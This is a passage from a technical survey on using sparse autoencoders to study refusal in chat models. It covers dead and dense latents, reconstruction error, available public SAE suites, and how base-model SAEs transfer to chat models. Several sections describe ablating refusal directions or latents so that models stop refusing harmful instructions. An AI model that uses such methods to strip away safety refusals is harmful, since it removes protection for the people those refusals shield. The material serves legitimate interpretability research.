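Current language-model SAEs mostly avoid dead latents. *Qwen-Scope*, which uses the same auxiliary loss, reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. Dead latents may still be a problem in very sparse SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, they became more common at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

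### Latents that fire too often

The opposite fault is the *dense latent*, which researchers usually define as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more of these than gated SAEs. Among the densest latents for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found one that fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of a text, and another that fired less and less as the text went on. A third fired on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates, but its weaker activations had no apparent meaning.

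Dense latents can distort an SAE's interpretability score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual score averages over latents regardless of how often each fires. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, and 20 of the latents each fire on half of all tokens. Those 20 are 0.1% of the dictionary and barely affect the average, but they make up a tenth of the active latents on a typical token.

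McDougall and colleagues removed overactive latents from Gemma Scope 2 by penalising frequent latents during training. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the estimator that trains the JumpReLU thresholds can also lower the frequency of particular latents. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

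A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* disputes that removing these latents necessarily improves the SAE, since a frequent latent may correspond to something the model represents on most tokens. If so, splitting it into rarer latents would raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream and are not simply artifacts of training. They removed the space spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents formed. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions,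 which makes sense because a latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of one line.

Some of the lines have a clear role, such as tracking the position in a sentence or adjusting how confident the next prediction is. Others seem to change their meaning with the text. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered with this pair and asked a language model which of the two latents each continuation matched. The answer was unclear 4% of the time with examples from the same passage, but 71% of the time with examples from other passages. A latent like this could appear to represent fraud on a handful of prompts about fraud and represent something else on other prompts.

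The penalty could also make refusal research harder. In a chat corpus, a signal that marks the assistant's turn could appear on half of all tokens. If the SAE can't represent that signal with one frequently active latent, it has to split it across several latents or leave it out.

### Silent, rare or missing

Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred harmful prompts through a chat model and a certain latent never fires. It may be dead, or it may be a working latent for something rare. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it stays silent over N of them is:

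(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For a latent that fires once per million tokens:

| Tokens checked | Chance of silence |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 (a few hundred short prompts) | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 4 million | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

The real chance that the latent never fires is higher because activations cluster. If it fires 20 times in each document on its topic, such a document appears only once per 20 million tokens, and the chance that the latent never fires in 4 million tokens is about 82%. The choice of text also matters, because a latent that never fires on web pages may fire in conversations.

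Failure to fire on a set of harmful prompts is poor evidence that a latent is dead, because harmful prompts aren't a random sample of text. A latent for forged prescriptions, for example, won't fire until a prompt mentions them. But a latent for harmful requests in general should fire on many of the prompts, so a latent that fires on none of them probably represents something else.

A latent that fires occasionally may still be useless. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that latents often fell into two groups, one firing on roughly one token in 100,000 and the other on one in 10 million. Almost all latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were, and they concluded that the rarer group was a by-product of training. The silent latents in *SynthSAEBench* also turned out to fire occasionally. A count of dead latents therefore understates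 how many latents in a dictionary are useless, and the only way to tell whether a rare latent means anything is to read the text that activates it.

When a concept has no latent, the dictionary contains nothing to inspect for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The test covered only the five strongest latents on the last token of a borough's name, so it could have missed a weaker one. The paper also found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, an SAE with 16,000 live latents would have one for most things mentioned at least once per 16,000 tokens, and it would take about a billion live latents to have an even chance of one for a concept that appears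 once in a billion tokens. The rule comes from single-word names of elements, cities, animals and foods, so it is only a rough guide to something like refusal. Still, many specific harms appear less than once per 16,000 tokens in ordinary text, and a small dictionary probably has no latent for them.

The weak point of using SAEs to search for dangers is that they may miss an important concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, distinguishes the chance that a concept is present when its latent fires from the chance that an SAE finds an important concept at all. Researchers usually report the first. Even a live latent for the right concept may not fire where a narrower one has taken its place, a fault known as absorption.

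The lack of a refusal latent therefore doesn't show that the model has no concept of refusal. Several latents can carry the information jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A difference in means or a linear probe can also find a direction in the activations that no latent matches. If that direction represents refusal, the SAE has failed to capture it.

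One way to get the missing latents is to train the SAE on narrower text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs reconstructed medical text better than ones trained on broad data. Training on harmful requests and refusals might similarly supply the missing latents for refusal, but the SAE would describe little else.

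### The reconstruction error

Whatever the latents fail to capture ends up in the *reconstruction error*, ε = x − x̂. The full activation is:

x = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + ε

The error can be large. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in ε. A wider dictionary reduces the error, but Gao and colleagues could fit their results better by assuming that some would remain however many latents they added. They also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are present by then. This is a problem for jailbreak researchers, who often read the model's activity at the very end of a long prompt.

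A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the SAE has captured refusal. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, of which 4 lies along the refusal direction r̂. An SAE that missed this direction completely and rebuilt everything else would have an FVU of only 0.04. It is better to measure the refusal signal itself, which splits up in the same way as the activation:

x · r̂ = b_dec · r̂ + f_1 (d_1 · r̂) + f_2 (d_2 · r̂) + … + ε · r̂

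If a signal of 10 is made up of 1 from the constant, 5 from the latents and 4 from the error, the latents explain half of it. A study that lists the latents without reporting the error makes the explanation look complete.

The reconstruction error ε also affects ablation experiments. Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent by subtracting f_i d_i from the original activation, which keeps ε. If the model still refuses afterwards, ε may carry part of the refusal signal. Another method sets the latent to zero and passes on the SAE's reconstruction, which discards ε. If the model then stops refusing, the loss of ε could be the cause, so the fair baseline is the refusal rate on the reconstruction with no latent ablated.

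## Which autoencoders are public

As of late 2026, there are public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen models from Qwen2.5 onwards. There are also a few for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Allen AI's Olmo 3. Many of the public SAEs are for base models, and many of the rest cover only one layer. Far fewer chat models have SAEs for every layer, which are needed to follow a refusal through the whole model. These are mainly the Gemma 3 chat models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

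### The Gemma, Llama and Qwen suites

The first Gemma Scope fully covers the base models Gemma 2 2B and 9B but has little for the rest of the family. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists residual-stream SAEs at three layers of the 27B base model and three layers of the 9B chat model. Joad and colleagues used those three chat-model layers for the Gemma part of their refusal study.

Gemma Scope 2 is far more complete, covering five sizes of Gemma 3, each as a base model and as a chat model. To train the chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public chat datasets and had Gemma write the replies, so any refusals in that text are Gemma's own. Google's *Analyze Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2* lists refusal mechanisms among the things to study with the suite.

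Every layer of every Gemma 3 model has SAEs in two widths. Four layers per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have 12 residual-stream SAEs each (four widths at three sparsity levels). In the model card for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues recommend these four layers to anyone who isn't tracing a computation through the whole model. They suggest a width of 64k or 256k and an L0 of 30 to 60. For one combination of width and L0, they also trained copies from different random seeds, so a researcher can check whether a refusal latent reappears in an independent run.

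The largest suite for Llama is *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. It contains 256 dictionaries, with two widths for each of four positions in all 32 layers. The positions are the three that Gemma Scope uses, plus a transcoder.

*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, of which only Qwen3.5-27B is a chat model. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. For these two, the narrow dictionaries have k = 50 and the wide ones k = 100. A researcher who finds a clearer refusal latent in a wide dictionary can't tell whether the width or the extra active latents made the difference.

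All the suites in this table are on Hugging Face. A dash marks a detail to look up in the release's own files.

| Model | Kind | Layers and sites | Width | L0 | Design | Licence | Publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | base | all; residual, attention, MLP | 16k to 1M | varies by file | JumpReLU | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
| Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34; residual | 131k | varies by file | JumpReLU | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
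| Gemma 2 9B IT | chat | 9, 20, 31; residual | 16k, 131k | varies by file | JumpReLU | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | base and chat | all; residual, attention, MLP | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | JumpReLU | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
| The same Gemma 3 models | base and chat | four layers each; same sites | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1M (residual only) | 10, 50, 150 | JumpReLU | CC BY 4.0 | Google |
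| Llama 3.1 8B | base | all; residual, attention, MLP, transcoder | 32k, 128k | — | TopK | Apache 2.0 | OpenMOSS |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3.5-2B-Base | base | all; residual | 32k | 50, 100 | TopK | — | Qwen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | base | all; residual | 64k | 50, 100 | TopK | — | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-27B | chat | all; residual | 80k | 50, 100 | TopK | — | Qwen |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | base | all; residual | 32k, 128k | 50 (32k), 100 (128k) | TopK | — | Qwen |

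In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a further suite of JumpReLU SAEs, for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. For the two smaller models, they trained SAEs at three sites in every layer, with widths of 16k and 65k for the 1.7B model and 16k for the 4B. The target L0 is 80, with a second set at 160 for the 1.7B model. The June 2026 paper calls this a public release, but according to a footnote the code and weights will be released "in the coming months". They may not be available yet, so anyone planning a study around them should check first.

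These SAEs would have two drawbacks for refusal research. He et al. trained them on a chat model's activations, but the text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, rather than conversations. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B also cover only layers 0 to 8 of the residual stream. To steer refusal in the smaller models, He et al. chose layer 18 of the 1.7B model and layer 19 of the 4B, so the 8B SAEs probably stop too early to include the decision to refuse.

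### Chat models and other families

Most SAEs for Llama chat models come from smaller releases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Andy Arditi, who led the work on the refusal direction, released SAEs for the same seven evenly spaced layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. He made them to study harmful personas in fine-tuned models, but they work just as well for studying refusal. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers every layer of a much smaller chat model.

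EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* is a second set for the base model Llama 3.1 8B. It uses a variant of TopK training that lets the user choose the number of active latents afterwards. The user can therefore check within one dictionary whether a harm latent appears only at high L0, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs require comparing separately trained dictionaries, whose latents don't correspond one to one.

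For OpenAI's open-weight models, Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists Arditi's BatchTopK SAEs from September 2025. Goodfire has another SAE at layer 15, which it labels a hackathon project. None of the releases listed here covers the larger gpt-oss-120b.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a chat model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains one SAE for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model this large, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that most strongly activate each latent. Researchers can use these to see what a latent responds to, but not to test it by steering. A more practical option is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* and qresearch's *SAEs* both cover it, and qresearch also has an SAE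 for the 70B version.

The newest models mostly have an SAE at one middle layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) credits four Qwen3 SAEs to Adam Karvonen and one for Olmo 3 32B to Bartosz Cywiński. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, small Qwen3.5 models and Olmo 3 7B. Olmo could be especially useful for studying refusal because its developer publishes the training data, including the examples that teach the model to refuse. However, the Olmo SAEs from Chanin and Cywiński are for base models. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* covers a reasoning version, and the text used to train its SAEs includes instruction data.

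| Model | Kind | Layers | Width | L0 | Design | Publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | chat | 19 | — | 91 | — | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | chat | 50 | — | 121 | — | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | chat | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | 131k | — | — | Andy Arditi |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | chat | all 16 | 32k | 32 | TopK | individual upload |
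| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 23, 29 (residual and MLP) | 262k | adjustable | MultiTopK | EleutherAI |
| gpt-oss-20b | chat | several, including 11 and 15 | 131k | — | BatchTopK | Andy Arditi |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 37 | 29k (mathematics SAE) | 128 | TopK | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 19 | — | 93 | — | qresearch |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | chat | 14, 18, 20, 32 | 65k | 80 (32B: —) | BatchTopK | Adam Karvonen |
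| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4B | chat | 11, 15 | 65k | — | Matryoshka | David Chanin |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 31B | — | 17, 21, 30 | 65k (31B: 131k) | — | Matryoshka | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 7B | base | 16 | 65k | — | Matryoshka | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 32B | base | 32 | 131k | — | BatchTopK | Bartosz Cywiński |

EleutherAI's SAEs and Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 are under the permissive MIT licence. An SAE's licence doesn't replace the language model's, so anyone who runs a Llama SAE on Llama still has to accept Meta's terms.

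Almost none of these releases used training text chosen for its relevance to refusal. An exception is *sae-qwen2.5-0.5B-res*, a small release for layers 16 to 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its training mix includes pairs of safer and less safe replies and a set of jailbreak prompts. The model has only half a billion parameters and the SAE was trained on only 100 million tokens, so this release is better for trying out a method than for drawing conclusions about larger models.

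### Hugging Face, SAELens and Neuronpedia

Hugging Face is a website that stores models and datasets. An SAE's repository there contains the weights and usually a configuration file and a model card, which describes how the SAE was trained. Anyone can upload an SAE, so the descriptions vary a lot in quality.

SAELens is a Python library for loading and training SAEs. It downloads an SAE's weights when a user gives the names of the release and the SAE. Its `encode` function converts a model's activations into SAE features, and `decode` reconstructs the activations from those features. The activations can come from Hugging Face's Transformers library, or from tools such as nnsight that let a researcher change them while the model runs. An SAE in a format that SAELens doesn't support needs a custom loader.

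Users can look up what a latent responds to on Neuronpedia. Each latent has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it promotes and how often it fires. The page also has a box for testing new text. Users can search more than 50 million latents by description, or enter a prompt to see which latents it activates. They can also steer some models without running them on their own hardware. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, its batch interface accepted up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each, which is too short for many jailbreak prompts.

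Decode Research maintains both SAELens and Neuronpedia, which are closely integrated. But Neuronpedia doesn't host every SAE. For *Qwen-Scope*, Lin and Chanin list one layer each for three of the seven models. The remaining SAEs have no ready-made pages, so researchers have to collect activating texts for them themselves.

Neuronpedia's labels are a starting point at best. A language model writes them from a sample of activating text, and Neuronpedia rewrote many of the Gemma Scope labels in 2025 with a newer explainer. If a paper identifies a latent only as "refusal to assist with crime", readers may be unable to find its page a year later, so papers should give the SAE's full name and the latent's index. The sample also matters because some latents may fire only in conversations. For Arditi's chat-model SAEs, Neuronpedia shows examples from both conversations and other text.

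### What is missing

Joad and colleagues had to leave Qwen-7B-Chat out of their SAE analysis because no public SAE was available for it. Many SAEs now exist for Qwen models, including Arditi's for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but none of them helps with Qwen-7B-Chat, which belongs to the first Qwen generation. Someone starting a new study would do better to choose the SAE before the model.

Joad and colleagues name Llama 3 8B Instruct as their Llama model, but the SAE release they cite is Arditi's for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later checkpoint. They wrote that the available SAEs matched the models they steered. Unless they switched models for that part of the study, the latents they report for Llama come from a mismatched model and SAE.

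They also say that the limited availability of SAEs makes it hard to extend the work to models of 70 billion parameters or more. The tables support this, since the largest models have an SAE at only one layer. Researchers can use it to see what is present at that layer, but not how the model gets from recognising harm to refusing. Even for smaller models, Joad and colleagues suspect that the public SAEs bias research towards later layers, where coverage is more common. This bias is serious for work on refusal, because whether a model refuses seems to be determined mostly in the early and middle layers.

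In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed no models from Mistral and none of Microsoft's Phi models. SAEs for Phi-3 have existed since at least 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues used them to steer refusal, so the gap may be because researchers don't always publish their SAEs in a form others can find. Neuronpedia lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash but names no SAE release for it. The site also hosts other interpretability tools, so a listed model doesn't necessarily have an SAE.

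### Checks before use

Using the wrong SAE often produces no error message, because SAELens accepts activations from any source as long as they have the right number of coordinates. Activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B all have 4,096 coordinates, so an SAE for one of these models will run on the other two and return a list of active latents, whose labels would be meaningless.

The exact name of the checkpoint is therefore the first thing to compare. Naming conventions differ between developers. Google adds "it" to the names of its Gemma 3 chat models and Meta adds "Instruct", but Alibaba marks the base model, so Qwen3-8B is the chat version and Qwen3-8B-Base is the base version. Model cards can also be wrong. In the card for the Gemma 3 4B chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues at one point describe them as SAEs for the 270M base model, apparently a leftover from another card.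 The sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to their paper, contains layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. When a card is unclear, the configuration file is a better guide.

Layer numbers are just as easy to get wrong. McDougall and colleagues count from 0, while the Qwen Team counts from 1 in its paper. Neuronpedia lists a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 11 of Qwen3.5-2B, which could be the eleventh or the twelfth layer, depending on the convention used. The Transformers library adds another offset because its list of residual-stream vectors starts with the token embeddings, before any layer has run. The output of layer L, counting from 0, is therefore entry L + 1, as *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* specifies. Entry L holds the output of the previous layer. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the latents may still look sensible if the wrong entry is used.

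"Attention output" refers to different vectors in different SAE releases. In Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, it is the vector before the attention block's final linear transformation, while in He and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen, it is the vector after that transformation.

Normalisation matters because a latent's bias and threshold are fixed. Suppose a latent computes w · x − 5 and sets negative values to zero. An activation with w · x = 8 gives it a strength of 3. At half the scale, the same activation gives w · x = 4, and the latent outputs zero. The wrong scale changes which latents fire as well as how strongly. Both Gemma Scope releases take raw activations, but other autoencoders may require the user to scale them.

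For refusal experiments, the prompt should go through the model's own chat template, including the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Printing the token list once will show whether the start-of-sequence token appears twice, which happens with some combinations of template and tokeniser. Reconstruction should also be measured without the first token, because its activation can be large enough to hide errors on the others. If the first activation in a 50-token prompt has a squared length of 10,000 and the others have about 1, an SAE that reconstructs the first token perfectly and gets the other 49 completely wrong, with a squared error of 1 each, still has an FVU of about 0.005 over the whole prompt.

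If Neuronpedia hosts the SAE, a researcher can quickly test their set-up by picking a latent, running one of its example texts locally and comparing the latent's activations with Neuronpedia's, token by token. If they match, the checkpoint, layer, site and scale are all probably right.

The last step is to measure L0 and FVU, first on ordinary text and then on the study's prompts. For a JumpReLU SAE, an L0 far from the published value is a warning sign. L0 is of little use for checking a TopK SAE, which selects k latents for any input. FVU works for both, and a value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than returning the mean activation. If FVU is high on ordinary text, the likely cause is a mistake in the set-up. If it is high only on the jailbreak prompts, the SAE probably represents that kind of text poorly.

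## Using a base model's autoencoder on its chat model

Researchers who want to study refusal often have an SAE only for the base model. It will also run on the chat model, because post-training doesn't change the number of coordinates in an activation. To be useful there, it has to reconstruct the chat model's activations accurately, and its dictionary has to contain directions that can represent refusal. Reconstruction usually transfers well, but there is less evidence on whether the dictionary can represent refusal, and that evidence is less encouraging.

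### How well reconstruction transfers

In 2024, researchers tested transfer on three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the original Gemma 2B. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model using the Pile, a large collection of text from the web, books and code. They then applied each SAE to the other model in the pair. These are the results for Mistral, again on text from the Pile:

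| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Unexplained variance | Delta loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 31.9% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 30.8% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 39.1% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 47.4% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base SAE explained 8 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE and used 25 more latents per token, but both SAEs raised the loss by almost the same amount. The extra error seems to lie mostly in parts of the activation that have little effect on next-token predictions. Results on Qwen were similar.

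The researchers also tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions with replies written by the Mistral chat model. On the replies, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.33 and the chat SAE by 0.30. Either SAE roughly tripled the original loss, which was only 0.16 because the model had written the replies by picking its most likely token each time. Neither SAE was trained on conversations, so comparing the two doesn't show how much that gap in training affected the loss.

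The base SAE reconstructed activations with extreme norms so badly that the researchers left them out of the figures above. These activations made up less than 1% of the total, but including them raised the SAE's mean squared error on the Mistral chat model from 1,327 to more than 700,000. Nearly all of that model's outliers came from start-of-sequence tokens and newlines. Newlines matter for refusal studies because some chat templates end with one.

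Transfer also failed for the original Gemma 2B. The weights of its base and chat versions differ more than usual, so comparing two models' weights may help predict when transfer will fail.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that switching from web text to conversations worsened the reconstructions of base-model SAEs more than switching from the base model to the chat model. They trained TopK SAEs at three depths in six base models (two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). Each SAE had 65,536 latents and a k of 100, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the base models ran on conversations instead of web text, and by another 2 to 3 points when the chat models ran on the same kind of conversations.

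SAEs trained directly on the chat models and conversations left about 9 points less variance unexplained than the transferred ones. They were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the loss from transfer is probably larger than 9 points. The Qwen2.5 SAEs were an exception and lost little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pre-training data. That would explain why Qwen's base and chat models are similar, but not so clearly why an SAE trained on web text should handle conversations well.

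### Feature drift

One explanation for the transfer is that a base model and its chat version have similar activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models and measured the cosine similarity between the two activations for each token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.9 for about 17% of tokens in the middle layers and about 13% in the early and late layers.

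Since the SAEs still worked reasonably well overall, Galichin and colleagues proposed a different explanation, *feature drift*. On this account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. A base SAE still has the right directions for the chat model, but different latents fire. They tested this on the tokens with a similarity below 0.9, using two ratios:

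explained ratio = squared error between x_chat and its SAE reconstruction ÷ squared error between x_chat and x_base

intersection ratio = number of latents active in both models ÷ number active in at least one

Suppose the base activation is (1, 0), the chat activation is (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE reconstructs the chat activation as (0.6, 0.2). The reconstruction has a squared error of 0.2. Using the base activation in place of the reconstruction would give an error of 0.4, so the explained ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the SAE captures some of what changed between the models. The measured values were between 0.3 and 0.7.

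The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, between 18 and 67 are active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model reuses the base model's features in new combinations.

Both ratios are weaker evidence than they look. If two activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 19% of the squared length of either one (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), so any SAE with an error smaller than that automatically gets an explained ratio below 1 on these tokens. A low intersection ratio is also unsurprising, because two activations this different would probably share few latents even if they came from the same model, a comparison Galichin and colleagues did not make. More than 80% of tokens had a similarity of at least 0.9, so similar activations probably do explain much of the transfer.

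### Latents found only in the chat model

If fine-tuning creates new features, a base SAE may have no latent for them. A crosscoder can look for such features when it is trained on the activations of two models together. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In their crosscoder, each latent has one activation strength but two decoder directions:

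x̂_base = b_base + f_1 d_1,base + f_2 d_2,base + …

x̂_chat = b_chat + f_1 d_1,chat + f_2 d_2,chat + …

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction to almost nothing. Earlier researchers therefore treated latents with a near-zero base direction as specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that this can be wrong when the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty:

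penalty for latent j = f_j × (length of d_j,base + length of d_j,chat)

The penalty can remove a weak but real base direction. It can also let a shared concept split into two latents. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2f. Separate latents for the base and chat models incur f each, for the same total, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. The chat model's latent then looks new even though the base model represents the same concept.

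Minder and colleagues detected these cases by calculating how strongly each supposedly chat-only latent's chat direction was present in the base model's activations, both in the reconstruction and in the error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. A crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty had fewer chat-only latents, but most passed the same test. BatchTopK discourages splitting because two latents take up two of the limited active places.

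Several of the genuine latents were related to refusal. One fired strongly after a request for bomb-making instructions but not after a message expressing dislike of French people. Another did the reverse. Many chat-only latents depended on the chat format, and 40% of them fired mostly on template tokens.

These latents also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They split the 3,176 latents most associated with the chat model into two halves by how chat-specific they were. Near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half by 6%. Using every latent reduced it by 78%, so even this dictionary missed part of the difference between the models.

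Both findings could be true. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in new contexts. Suppose the base model has a direction for a character in a story declining a request, and the chat model also uses it at the end of harmful prompts. The crosscoder could assign a separate latent to the second use. That latent would appear to be chat-only because the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens.

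A latent's label from the base model may be wrong for the chat model. Someone who reuses a base SAE has to collect new activating examples from the chat model, using its chat template, before deciding what a latent represents.

### Training text and the refusal direction

A direct test of whether an SAE captures refusal is to run the activations for harmful and harmless prompts through it and calculate the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The decoder bias cancels out, which leaves:

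r_SAE = Δ_1 d_1 + Δ_2 d_2 + …

Here Δ_i is latent i's mean strength on harmful prompts minus its mean strength on harmless ones. If r_SAE is close to the true refusal direction r, the dictionary can represent r, and the latents with the largest Δ_i contribute most to it. If a few latents account for most of r, they may show what it consists of.

Later in 2024, the team that ran the Mistral test applied this method to Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on the same middle layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training text. One was trained on the Pile, with every passage wrapped in Qwen's chat template, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots.

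The difference was modest by the usual measures. On conversations, the SAE trained on LMSYS left 19% of the variance unexplained with an L0 of 57, compared with 25% and 75 for the SAE trained on the Pile. On text from the Pile, the Pile SAE did better.

For refusal, the difference was much larger. The researchers calculated the true direction, r, from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The LMSYS SAE gave an r_SAE much closer to r than the Pile SAE did. They then ranked each SAE's latents by the size of Δ, took the top few, and found the combination of their decoder directions that best matched r. One latent from the LMSYS SAE matched r better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

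The top latents were also easier to connect with refusal. These interpretations come from a quick look at the text that activated each latent most strongly:

| SAE | Δ | What the latent responds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | Template tokens after a harmful request, often a sexual one |
| LMSYS | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless request |
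| Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often after the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless request |

To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers identified, for each SAE, the latent whose decoder direction was closest to r, then ablated that direction at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, ablating the LMSYS direction prevented more refusals than ablating the Pile direction, and slightly more than ablating r. The Pile latent often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it probably represented mentions of harm in general. Harmful requests to an assistant are much rarer in ordinary text than in chat data, which may be why the Pile SAE had no clear latent for them.

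The text used to train an SAE mattered more than whether it was trained on the base or chat model. The researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and one using conversations, and tested how well they reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on conversations did better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its closest latent was nearer to that direction. Even an SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, beat the Pile SAE on many of the tests.

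The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and one SAE per combination of model and dataset, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the differences. All the SAEs used the older ReLU design, and a much wider dictionary might learn a refusal latent even from web text. The ablation test counted refusals without systematically checking whether the answers were harmful or the model had become less capable. The result is still plausible, and it agrees with Galichin and colleagues' finding that changing the text hurts reconstruction more than changing the model.

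### Rebuilding refusal from a base SAE

Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B using a base SAE trained on web text. They computed the refusal direction from the chat model at layer 15, on the last token of the template. They then selected the k latents whose mean strength rose most on harmful prompts and fitted a combination of their decoder directions to r, allowing only non-negative weights. They made the selection twice, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's:

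| Number of latents | Cosine with r, chosen on the chat model | Cosine with r, chosen on the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
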